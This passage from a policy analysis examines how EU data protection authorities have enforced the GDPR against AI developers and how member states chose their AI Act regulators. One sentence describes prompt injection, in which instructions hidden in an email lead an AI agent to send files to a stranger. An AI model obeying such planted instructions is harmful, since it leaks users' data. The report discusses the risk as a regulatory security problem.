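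The new rules also make authorities raise disagreements earlier. The lead authority must send the others a summary of the main issues within three months of confirming its role, and they can comment on it. If they can't agree on the scope of an investigation into a complaint, the EDPB decides before the investigation continues. After that, the other DPAs can reopen the question only in limited circumstances. The argument over the scope of the Meta investigations began only after the DPC had finished its work, and the new rules should prevent most disputes of that kind.

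The deadlines are weak, though. Under Article 14, a step taken late is still valid, so a DPA that misses its deadline keeps the case. It does face some pressure, because a court deciding whether a DPA has neglected a complaint must take missed deadlines into account. If the lead authority overruns its extended deadline, another DPA that has warned of a need to act may also impose temporary measures in its own country. The ICCL (2023) had asked for a nine-month limit on draft decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the final text might entrench old problems and create new ones.

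The 15-month period starts when the lead authority confirms its competence after receiving a complaint. The regulation also applies to inquiries that a DPA opens on its own initiative, as in the TikTok case, but these have no complaint and therefore no obvious start date. This gap matters particularly for AI, because few people would know to complain about a frontier model, so DPAs would often have to open these investigations themselves.

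Dale Sunderland, a commissioner at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), supports the regulation overall but told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in November 2025 that there was a "question mark" over its time limits. About 45% of the DPC's staff already worked on complaints, not counting those on large-scale enforcement. Sunderland feared that the deadlines could require many more staff or take people away from "more proactive, interventionist work". The fear is reasonable, since complaints already crowd out own-initiative inquiries at many DPAs, and the reform could make this problem with their mandate worse.

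### Model releases within a single case

OpenAI went from its first GPT model to ChatGPT while the Facebook case, which concerned a single legal question, was pending. The complaint came shortly before the first GPT model, which appeared in June 2018. GPT-2 followed in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a month before the DPC's final decision.

When the TikTok inquiry began in September 2021, GPT-3 was still OpenAI's main language model. By the time the inquiry ended 43 months later, the company had released ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, an average of about one major release every seven months.

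The new deadlines would help, but not enough if developers release models faster than regulators decide cases. If a developer released a major model every four months, a disputed case that took 26 months would span six or seven releases, and one that took 38 months would span nine or ten. Even the 15 months allowed for a first draft would span three or four.

How much delay matters depends on the subject of the case. A finding that a particular model gave dangerous help with hacking would be of little use if it came six models later. A ruling on a company's practices, such as how it tests models before release or its legal basis for training them, could still apply to the newest model. The question noyb raised about Meta's advertising in 2018 was just as relevant in 2022. A slow regulator might therefore be useful for overseeing a developer's general practices, but to deal with individual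 models it would need something like the GDPR's urgent procedure.

### Are national cases any faster?

If the one-stop-shop were the main cause of delay, domestic cases should be much quicker. The EDPB's report for 2025 gives start and end dates for some of them.

| Case | Type | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's legal basis for advertising (Ireland) | Cross-border | May 2018 – December 2022 | 55 |
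| Facial matching by the social protection department (Ireland) | National | July 2021 – June 2025 | 47 |
| TikTok's transfers to China (Ireland) | Cross-border | September 2021 – April 2025 | 43 |
| Data breach at a bank (Greece) | National | July 2022 – January 2025 | 30 |
| Access to an estate company's client database (Czechia) | National | June 2023 – June 2025 | 24 |
| Exposed customer data at a pharmaceutical wholesaler (Estonia) | National | February 2024 – September 2025 | 19 |
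| Login rules at the public broadcaster (Denmark) | National | January 2025 – October 2025 | 9 |

The DPC took longer over its case against an Irish government department than over its case against TikTok, although no other DPA had a say in the department's case. This suggests that the cross-border procedure alone does not explain the delays. The cases from other countries were quicker, but most of them also look simpler.

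Seven cases can't settle the matter. The EDPB's report didn't select them at random, and some authorities may have counted from the complaint while others counted from the start of the inquiry. The dates also don't show when an authority was working on a case and when the file sat in a queue, so the same delay could come from a difficult investigation, a shortage of staff or a lack of interest. In the Facebook case, noyb accuses the DPC of dragging out the procedure and says that Meta relied on ten confidential meetings with the DPC, but the dates alone can't confirm this account.

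The Facebook dates allow a rough estimate of how much time a single EU regulator would save. It would have no other authorities to consult and no dispute to refer, so it would avoid most of the 15 months that followed the Irish draft. The 40 months before the draft would shrink only if the regulator also investigated faster, and the years in court would remain. But the EU would lose the check that the other DPAs provided when they overruled Ireland on Meta's contract argument.

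A network of 27 new AI agencies would be no faster if it copied the GDPR's one-stop-shop, because 26 of them would still have to wait for the lead authority's draft decision.

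## What data protection authorities have done about AI

DPAs were dealing with AI before the AI Act made other bodies responsible for it. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) told members of the European Parliament that DPAs had already been regulating AI through guidance and enforcement. Their work ranges from rulings on credit scores to a court case over the training of a chatbot. The best-known actions against frontier developers came from Italy and Ireland, whose authorities worked in very different ways.

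### Automated decisions across the EU

In *What should be the role of DPAs*, Mazur summarises a 2025 study, written with Novelli and Choińska, of DPAs' role under the AI Act and how active they have been on AI across the EU. Most DPAs had enforced data protection rules in cases about automated decision-making, meaning decisions that software makes with little or no human involvement. The researchers concluded that DPAs are well suited to overseeing high-risk AI systems.

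Credit scoring shows why that conclusion is plausible. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the score determines whether somebody gets a contract. The Austrian and Hamburg DPAs applied that ruling in their own decisions in 2025, according to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen. The AI Act also lists software that decides who gets a loan as high-risk, so these DPAs were already doing something close to the work they had asked for.

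Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* draws on a 2022 review of cases in which data protection authorities and courts used the GDPR's duties of transparency and fairness, as well as Article 22, against automated decisions. The transparency and fairness duties apply even when a human makes the final decision, such as when a recruiter chooses among applicants ranked by software.

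Still, having handled such cases is a modest qualification, since it can mean one decision or fifty. Many of the systems involved are also fairly simple, so an authority could have ruled on several without ever examining a large model. A credit score may come from a formula with a few dozen inputs, while a frontier model has billions of adjustable numbers and nobody can fully explain its answers. This probably explains why most of the officials FRA interviewed still reported almost no practical experience with such technologies.

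### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's DPA, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. TechTarget's *GDPR, EU AI Act will overlap as businesses face enforcement* cites the order as an example of how DPAs can use data protection law against AI.

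The leak prompted the order, but the Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training on it. It added that ChatGPT made false statements about real people and that nothing stopped children from using it.

In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban, most of them due by the end of that month:

- OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models.
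- It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and had to rely on consent or legitimate interest.
- People, including those who had never used ChatGPT, had to be able to object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or erased.
- Users had to confirm their age, and OpenAI had to submit a plan for a stronger age check by the end of May.
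- It had to run a public information campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order. It had published more information and added an age question and a form for objecting to training. It told the Garante that it could not yet correct false statements inside the model and offered to erase the information instead, which the Garante accepted. Like the Garante, a supervisor of frontier models might often ask for a safeguard that no developer knows how to build, and then have to judge whether the substitute is good enough.

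The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, and therefore no lead authority. OpenAI later made Ireland its European base, and the Garante passed its file to the Irish DPC to handle any ongoing issues. If the same leak happened today, the Garante would have to wait for the DPC or use the GDPR's urgency procedure.

OpenAI released GPT-4 just over two weeks before the Italian order, along with a document describing tests of whether the model would help people make dangerous chemicals and whether it could acquire resources on its own. A frontier safety regulator would have started with that document, but none of the Garante's conditions related to it.

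### The fines against OpenAI and Replika

The Garante did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, almost 21 months after its order, when it announced a €15 million penalty. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data before identifying a proper legal basis, had not been transparent, had failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 leak, and had not checked users' ages. It also ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period, and said it would appeal the amount, which no court had confirmed.

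Replika is a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante fined Luka €5 million 26 months later, in April 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the European Data Protection Board posted the news on 21 May. The Garante faulted Luka's legal basis, its privacy notice and its lack of an effective age check.

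These two cases help separate the possible causes of slow enforcement. With no lead authority to wait for, the Garante could impose an urgent measure within days, whereas the other DPAs waited more than three years for Ireland's draft decision on Facebook. But the Garante's full investigations still took about two years each, similar to many of the national cases in the EDPB's 2025 report. The cross-border procedure can't explain those two years, so the time must have gone into the investigation, the companies' defence, or the staff's other work.

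An urgent order also needs less evidence than a fine. The Garante could see from the outside that ChatGPT had no age check and that OpenAI had published little about training. If it had needed to find out how much the model could help a skilled hacker, ten days would probably not have been enough.

### Ireland's talks with developers

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has mostly tried to change products before they launch. Its supervision teams meet companies outside any formal inquiry, read their plans and recommend changes. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", meaning a voluntary arrangement for dealing with risks while a product is still being designed. The report covers one unit's work on multinational technology companies.

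According to the Data Protection Commission (2026), the team dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 and read thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents. The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The products included large language models, AI agents, facial recognition and software that estimates a user's age.

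AI has become a large part of this work. AI accounts for 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies, and generative AI accounts for 79% of that, or about a fifth of the total, according to a deputy commissioner quoted in Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the DPC held 1,222 supervision engagements on all subjects in 2025, 498 of them with multinational technology companies. The firm says the DPC started 57% of the engagements and companies started the rest.

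That last figure counts against the argument that complaints crowd out everything else a DPA does, because this DPA kept a team that chose most of its own work while its backlog of complaints grew. Its mandate evidently allows this, at least when the team has its own management and the authority has nearly 300 staff.

Most engagements ended in recommendations. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency was an issue in 72% of the supervision function's "decisions", which probably means recommendations and not formal rulings. Some companies had reasons for withholding information. A bank's fraud detector, for example, works less well if criminals know how it operates. The DPC accepted this concern but insisted that companies must inform people before using their data, and that explaining it afterwards doesn't make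 up for failing to do so. It also criticised notices that users would struggle to find.

The other main issue was whether companies could rely on "legitimate interests" to train AI. The DPC says it obtained significant improvements on legal basis, transparency, the protection of children, and data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than necessary. In one small example, the DPC raised concerns about the chatbot of Etsy, an online marketplace, and Etsy then added a link to its help centre and told users how long it kept their data.

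This is the DPC's own account of its success, and it is hard to check. Companies might have made some of the changes anyway, and a longer privacy notice counts as an improvement even if nobody reads it. But the DPC saw products from many of the largest AI developers before the public did, which few regulators could claim in 2021.

### Google, Meta and X

Talks with the DPC can delay a product even without a formal order. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, because the DPC had not yet received a proper impact assessment. Google launched it a month later and gave users more information and more control over their data.

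In June 2024, at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta paused a plan to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It began the training in May 2025, after improving its notices, simplifying the objection form and giving people more time to use it. This was a success if the DPC's aim should have been to give users a better chance to refuse, but not if it should have been to stop the training. The privacy group noyb argued that Meta should have asked for consent first, which most users would probably never have given.

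In August 2024 the DPC asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, which X had been doing since May. This was the first use of section 134 of the country's Data Protection Act, according to the law firm William Fry. Within days X promised the court that it would suspend its processing of those posts, and it later made the promise permanent. So a lead authority can act as quickly as Italy did when it is willing to go to court. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the harder question of whether the training had been lawful.

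In February 2026 the DPC opened another inquiry into X, over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok. This inquiry is closer to what most people mean by AI safety, because the harm comes from what the model produces. The DPC could investigate because a picture of an identifiable person is personal data.

### Training on private messages

AI agents made the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) work more urgent in late 2026. An agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from people who don't know the agent exists and never agreed to let it read them. On 4 December, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) revealed that several companies had planned to train their models on data that such tools extracted from private messages.

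The DPC had told those companies that training on private communications would break the GDPR, and after talks in the preceding weeks they committed not to do it. Several also agreed not to train on "special category" data, such as health records, which the law protects more strictly. Talks on that and other issues were continuing.

Of the changes the DPC has reported, excluding private messages from training was probably the biggest sacrifice for the companies. These messages are a huge source of natural writing that competitors can't copy from the web. The companies gave them up before training began, whereas a formal inquiry would have taken years and might have ended with an order to remove the messages from models already trained on them.

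Informal talks have drawbacks too. The DPC didn't name the companies, so their users can't tell whether the promise covers their own messages. It says it will work to ensure that companies keep their commitments, but a company can abandon a commitment more easily than it can defy a legal order. The other DPAs also had no draft decision to object to, unlike in the Facebook case.

The statement concerned the use of personal data for training. An agent with access to email also creates a security problem, because an attacker can hide instructions in a message that trick the agent into sending files to a stranger. A DPA could pursue that as a failure to protect personal data.

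### A common line on AI models

By 2024 DPAs disagreed about basic questions. Hamburg's DPA had argued that large language models contain no personal data, because they store numbers rather than sentences. If that was right, nobody could use the GDPR to demand that a developer correct or delete anything in the model itself. Other authorities were already treating a model's false statements about people as a data protection problem.

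In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion, which the Board had to produce within 14 weeks, the maximum the GDPR allows. The Board issued Opinion 28/2024 in December, answering three questions. GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern* describes the opinion as an attempt to harmonise enforcement.

One question was whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The Board said that DPAs must decide this case by case. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training set, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. A model would fail this test if it completed the phrase "Maria Rossi lives at" with the real address of a private person whose details were in its training text, even if the model did not contain the address as readable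 text.

The Board also said that developers can rely on legitimate interests instead of asking everybody for consent, if they pass a three-step test. First, the developer must have a lawful and specific interest, such as building a chatbot. Second, it must need the personal data for that purpose, so it fails if it could train the model as well without the data. Third, the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's. This depends partly on whether those people could reasonably expect the use and whether the developer took precautions, such as filtering out sensitive details or offering an easy way to object.

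The last question was what happens if a developer trained a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the breach may make its later use unlawful too. A company that buys the model should therefore check how the developer made it. A DPA could order the developer to erase the training data or even the model. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation unless somebody feeds it new personal data.

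A developer can therefore take a model outside much of the GDPR by removing personal data from it thoroughly enough, which makes sense for privacy but not for frontier safety.

The Opinion says DPAs should consider how well a model resists attacks when they decide whether it is anonymous. These attacks include attempts to make the model reproduce its training text or to find out whether a given person's data was in the training set. Testers of dangerous capabilities similarly try hard to get a model to do what its maker says it won't.

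Case-by-case tests leave room for disagreement, which continued after the Opinion. Three months later, *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) argued that countries' contradictory readings of the GDPR were leading companies to halt the deployment of technology. Arnal blamed how countries implement the regulation, not the regulation itself. In March 2026, *GDPR enforcement* (Financier Worldwide, 2026) still found enforcement on AI uneven, with Italy among the most active countries.

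### Did data protection law slow model releases?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), looks at the downside of all this for users. GovAI's researchers listed 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 and compared when each became available in the US, the EU and the UK. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

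| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in access to the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. They tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than text models. Figueiredo (2026) stressed that GovAI found no strong evidence of delays caused by the AI Act. This is unsurprising, since the Commission couldn't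 enforce the Act's rules on these models until after the study period.

The UK's data protection law is still broadly similar to the EU's, so the wording of the law alone doesn't explain why delays were longer in the EU. GovAI thinks the gap probably comes from more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the rules apply to language models. The EU's procedure is probably part of the cause, since twenty-seven countries take longer to agree than one takes to decide. Aggressive enforcement is harder to reconcile with the usual view of DPAs as timid, though a few bold actions, such as Italy's, may be enough to make a developer cautious.

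The study is weakest on why companies delayed their products. Companies don't always explain a delay, and when they do, blaming a regulator is easier than admitting that a product wasn't ready. Meta had the most delays and was also in long-running disputes with European regulators, so its explanations deserve particular caution. The percentages also give minor and flagship models equal weight, and they cover only four American companies.

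A delay can also benefit users. Bard arrived in the EU with better information for them than it would have had a month earlier. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, said policymakers should treat delayed access as one factor when they design and apply AI rules. The study measured how often Europeans had to wait, but did not try to measure what they gained in privacy.

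Delays have become less common. GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies have become better at complying and that regulators have clarified the rules.

None of this slowed the spread of dangerous capabilities. During the 71 days when Europeans couldn't use Claude 3 Opus in its web app, developers in the EU could use the same model through its programming interface, and a criminal with some technical skill could have done so too. When danger was the reason for restricting a model, the decision came from its developer or the US government. GovAI mentions models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, which their developers released only to selected organisations, and US export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw models.

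### What the actions were about

The table sorts the actions on generative AI described above by their main subjects.

| Action | Legal basis | Transparency | Children | Accuracy | Security | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: order against ChatGPT, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data leak | – |
| Italy: OpenAI fine, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Unreported leak | – |
| Italy: Replika order and fine, 2023–2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
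| Ireland: delay of Google's Bard, 2023 | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Ireland: Meta's training on public posts, 2024–2025 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Ireland: X's training of Grok, from 2024 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Ireland: inquiry into Grok's images, 2026 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Ireland: supervision of about 180 products, 2021–2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Ireland: statement on AI agents, 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
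| EDPB: Opinion 28/2024 | Yes | – | – | – | Data extraction | – |

Nine of the ten concerned the legal basis for using personal data, and eight concerned transparency. Three concerned security, in each case because personal data had leaked or might leak. None of the ten examined whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or whether its developer could keep it under control.

A few actions dealt with issues close to frontier safety. The Replika case raised the question of whether a chatbot can harm vulnerable people by forming a bond with them, which is related to the manipulation risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The Garante treated it as a case about age checks and legal basis, because those were the rules it could enforce. It also treated ChatGPT's false statements as inaccurate personal data, whereas a safety regulator would treat them as a sign of an unreliable model.

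### Predicting how a DPA would handle a wider mandate

It is unfair to blame the DPAs for the empty last column, since the GDPR gave them no power to do the work it covers. But no DPA has yet had practice at that work.

The Italian and Irish DPAs each took only days to stop a powerful company's use of personal data, even though the general-purpose AI involved was new to everybody. A DPA with legal powers over frontier models could probably issue an urgent order just as fast. However, the Italian DPA acted on a leak that was already in the news, and X's users could find the training option in their settings. A model's ability to write working cyberattacks is not visible to users in the same way, so the regulator would first have to learn of it from the developer or by testing the model itself.

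The work of the supervision team at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the closest precedent for frontier AI oversight. The team reads developers' risk assessments before launch, has contacts at the large companies and has persuaded some of them to change their plans. That experience would be valuable in any AI regulator. But frontier risks would be harder for the DPC to assess. Its officials can tell that a plan to train on private emails is a legal problem. To assess a developer's report that a model gives novices "limited" help with virology, they would need to know whether the developer's test was any good and how much help is too much, and the law sets no clear line. Companies may also resist more, because rewriting a privacy notice takes a few days, while holding back a flagship model for three months could let a competitor get ahead.

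The Italian and Irish authorities are not typical either. Ireland's has years of contact with these companies, and Italy's, the Garante, has been unusually willing to act first. If the EU gave the same mandate to the authorities in all 27 member states, most would have neither advantage.

The delays described in GovAI's study also suggest what the early years of DPA oversight of frontier AI might look like. Almost 21 months passed between Italy's order against ChatGPT and the EDPB's opinion on AI models, and in that time developers had no common European answer on whether they could train on public posts. That question was about data protection, the DPAs' own subject, where they had decades of case law to draw on. They would have much less to guide them in deciding how well a developer must guard a model's weights.

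DPAs could build some of the missing skills without waiting for a new law. The EDPB's opinion already gives them a reason to test whether attacks can extract personal data from models. An authority that ran those attacks itself, instead of reading the developer's account of them, would learn how to test a model that the developer has trained to refuse requests.

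## Whom EU countries chose as their AI regulators

In July 2024 the DPAs asked to supervise high-risk AI. The EU's 27 governments had about a year to choose their regulators, and most missed the deadline. Those that did choose usually gave the DPA some of the work and put another body in the lead.

EU countries chose regulators for AI systems, such as hiring tools and police face recognition. The Commission alone oversees frontier models, so the national choices are only indirect evidence about whether DPAs should oversee frontier AI. They are still useful because governments had to compare DPAs with other agencies for related technical work, and some published their reasons.

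### What Articles 70 and 74(8) require

Article 70 of the AI Act required each member state to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority by 2 August 2025. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that test certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A country with several market surveillance authorities must make one of them the single point of contact.

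These authorities must be impartial and have enough money, staff and equipment. Subject to those requirements, governments can appoint any kind of public body, as the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* explains.

Article 74(8) narrows the choice for AI used in policing, border control, the courts and democratic processes. It requires governments to appoint either a DPA or a body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for the police. Those conditions closely resemble the GDPR's rules on the independence of DPAs, so a government that bypasses its DPA in these fields must still find or create a very similar body.

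A DPA with no role under Article 70 still has its GDPR powers. It can also act under Article 77, which lets authorities that protect fundamental rights request documents about high-risk systems and ask a market surveillance authority to test them. By June 2026 every member state had named its Article 77 authorities, with Hungary naming only its DPA.

### Fourteen plans in July 2025

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) compares the plans that were public on 23 July 2025, ten days before the deadline. Thirteen countries had announced nothing. Of the 14 with a plan, nine gave their DPA a role as a market surveillance authority, and one of those also made it the single point of contact. The other five (Czechia, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland) gave their DPAs no role.

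Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Poland and Spain planned to use new bodies or bodies with no earlier regulatory duties. The rest relied on established agencies. The planned number of market surveillance authorities ranged from one to 13 per country.

The total of nine out of 14 includes a DPA even if it is one of a dozen authorities and supervises only police software, so it is a weaker result for the DPAs than it sounds. Some of the plans were also uncertain. Bulgaria's came from a minor party in parliament, and the German document was an early draft that the government had not endorsed.

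Pinto gives three reasons for the delays. In France, authorities reportedly disagreed over who should get which powers. Luxembourg had a bill ready, but parliament was still examining it. Germany had held an early election, which slowed the government's work. None of these reasons has much to do with AI. A government that appoints an AI regulator is also dividing power among its own agencies, so it may not choose the body it considers most capable.

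### The position in 2026

Seven months after the deadline, the European Commission's list of contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin. The Commission marked three of those, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision. The only DPA on the list was Luxembourg's. However, the list was out of date, since it omitted Denmark, whose law had been in force since August 2025.

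A fuller table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the Act, shows that nine countries had both kinds of authority in place on 17 June 2026. Another 12 had partly completed the appointments, and six had appointed neither. The table below groups all 27 countries by the body that leads or coordinates the work, or that the government has proposed or indicated for the role.

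| Lead body | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Communications or network regulator | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden | 11 |
| Body for AI or digital matters | Malta, Poland, Slovakia, Spain | 4 |
| Ministry or government agency | Denmark, Hungary, Ireland | 3 |
| Consumer protection authority | France, Latvia | 2 |
| DPA | Luxembourg | 1 |
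| DPA together with a digital infrastructure inspectorate | Netherlands | 1 |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy | 1 |
| No clear choice | Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece | 4 |

The DPAs clearly lost their bid to be the single point of contact. Even in the Netherlands, where the April 2026 draft law would make the DPA a joint coordinator, the inspectorate would be the contact point.

DPAs were chosen more often as supporting authorities. Since Pinto's count, France, Malta, the Netherlands and Slovakia have given their DPAs a share of the work or proposed to. These four would bring the total to 13, but Bulgaria has still appointed nobody and Cyprus now lists only its communications commissioner. So DPAs have a formal role, or can expect one, in roughly a dozen countries.

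*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) is the latest mapping and covers the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It finds that 67% of them spread enforcement across existing authorities, while 26.7% concentrate it in one main body. The exact shares depend on debatable labels. For example, Cabas Arráiz counts the Netherlands as centralised, although the Dutch draft names ten authorities. The database also holds only 41 market surveillance authorities, fewer than the 42 that France, Ireland and the Netherlands have appointed or proposed between them. Still, most of the countries clearly prefer to share out the work, and moving the Netherlands to the other group would increase that majority.

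A country can have a law and still lack some of the regulators it needs. Denmark appointed its DPA, its court administration and its digital agency on time, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that nobody there yet supervised the Act's new transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes. A bill to fill the gap had lapsed because of the March election. The chair of Denmark's data ethics council objected that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no proper way to complain.

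### Germany's network regulator

Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as telecoms and electricity. The government explained why in the bill it sent to parliament in March 2026, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It had considered giving the Article 74(8) fields to an existing independent body such as the federal DPA, and it listed three objections:

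- Dividing the work among several authorities would blur their responsibilities and leave companies with several contacts.
- DPAs focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience of regulating products, so they might interpret the Act differently from the Bundesnetzagentur.
- AI specialists are scarce, and the authorities would compete for them while each built up the same skills.

The second objection is about the DPAs' mandate and the third is about capacity. The government didn't cite slow GDPR enforcement or the one-stop-shop, the two main complaints in the debate about DPAs and large technology companies.

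The federal and state DPAs had already answered the first objection in response to an earlier draft. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) pointed out that the DPAs would remain responsible for the same police systems under the Law Enforcement Directive, so adding the Bundesnetzagentur would create the duplication the government wanted to avoid. This argument is convincing for police databases and face recognition, which nearly always involve personal data, but less so for the rest of the Act, where a DPA may have no role.

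The German government's budget weakens the argument about scarce specialists, because it spreads them across many bodies and the body in charge, the Bundesnetzagentur, still has to learn about AI. The government planned 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, at a cost of about €13.5 million a year until 2028, and 26 at three other federal bodies that deal with cybersecurity, security technology and workplace safety. It also planned about €1 million a year for the federal DPA to cooperate with the Bundesnetzagentur. States and municipalities would bear about two-thirds of the total public cost of €49 million a year. The government expected the Bundesnetzagentur to need outside experts because its staff often lacked specialised knowledge of AI.

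The objection about product regulation is stronger for ordinary AI systems than for frontier models. Product regulators are used to checking goods against agreed technical standards. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Experience in testing products such as radios against a standard also gives regulators no obvious advantage in judging whether a model could escape its test environment.

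#### An independent chamber inside the regulator

Because Article 74(8) requires DPA-style independence, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur couldn't simply take over supervision of AI in policing, border control and justice. The final law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), creates a three-member chamber within the regulator. Its members are the regulator's president and vice-presidents, who decide by simple majority and may not take instructions from anyone. Staff answer only to these members while working for the chamber. The chamber must report to parliament every year.

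This is an easy way to meet the condition, but the same people also run an agency whose other AI work a ministry supervises, so they must ignore the ministry in one role and listen to it in the other. Hamburg's response to the draft objected that the members' seniority doesn't prove they have the expertise the directive requires. In *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025), the state DPAs called the plan a massive weakening of fundamental rights. They also claimed that the AI Act had already given them the job, but Article 74(8) allows an alternative. Businesses strongly supported the draft, according to heise online's *AI regulation*.

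Under the law, the chamber doesn't supervise AI used by the states' own public bodies, including the state police forces, which employ most German police officers. Each state decides who supervises this AI, so some could still choose their DPAs. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, the industry association Bitkom warned of a patchwork.

The other gap concerns tax. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the rules, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to act. If they can't agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which would then judge its own tax administration.

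### Dedicated bodies in Spain and Poland

Spain set up AESIA, an autonomous AI agency of its digital ministry, in 2023, before the AI Act was final. AESIA shares market surveillance with sector authorities, and Spain included its DPA, unlike the five countries that left theirs out. A country can therefore create a specialist agency without displacing its DPA, but companies then have more than one regulator.

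Poland went further by proposing a new commission as its only market surveillance authority. Its DPA had supported the European DPAs' bid but got no role of its own. Like Germany, the Polish government argued that specialists are scarce, but it applied the argument more consistently. According to Króliński, the draft gives seats to the financial supervisor, the competition authority, the telecoms regulator and the broadcasting council so that the commission understands banking and broadcasting as well as AI.

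The Polish plan would let a company ask the commission for a binding opinion on how the Act applies to its product, for example whether a tool counts as high-risk. This would give companies certainty early on, but every request would take up specialists' time, as complaints do at a DPA.

Poland's design may also conflict with Article 74(8), which requires the commission to be as independent as a DPA if it is to supervise police AI. Under the February 2026 draft, the digital ministry would run the commission's staff and budget. Germany at least put its chamber's staff under the chamber's exclusive direction while they work for it.

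### Opposite choices in Italy and France

Italy's DPA, the Garante, had one of the best claims in Europe to an AI role because it had stopped ChatGPT and fined OpenAI, but the government chose two other agencies. Italy's law of October 2025 made the national cybersecurity agency the market surveillance authority and contact point, and the digital agency the notifying authority.

A cybersecurity agency knows how attackers get into computer systems. This expertise is closer to frontier safety than most of a DPA's work, but less useful for deciding whether an exam-marking tool treats pupils fairly. Choosing a government security agency also raises the question of whether it is independent enough to oversee police AI.

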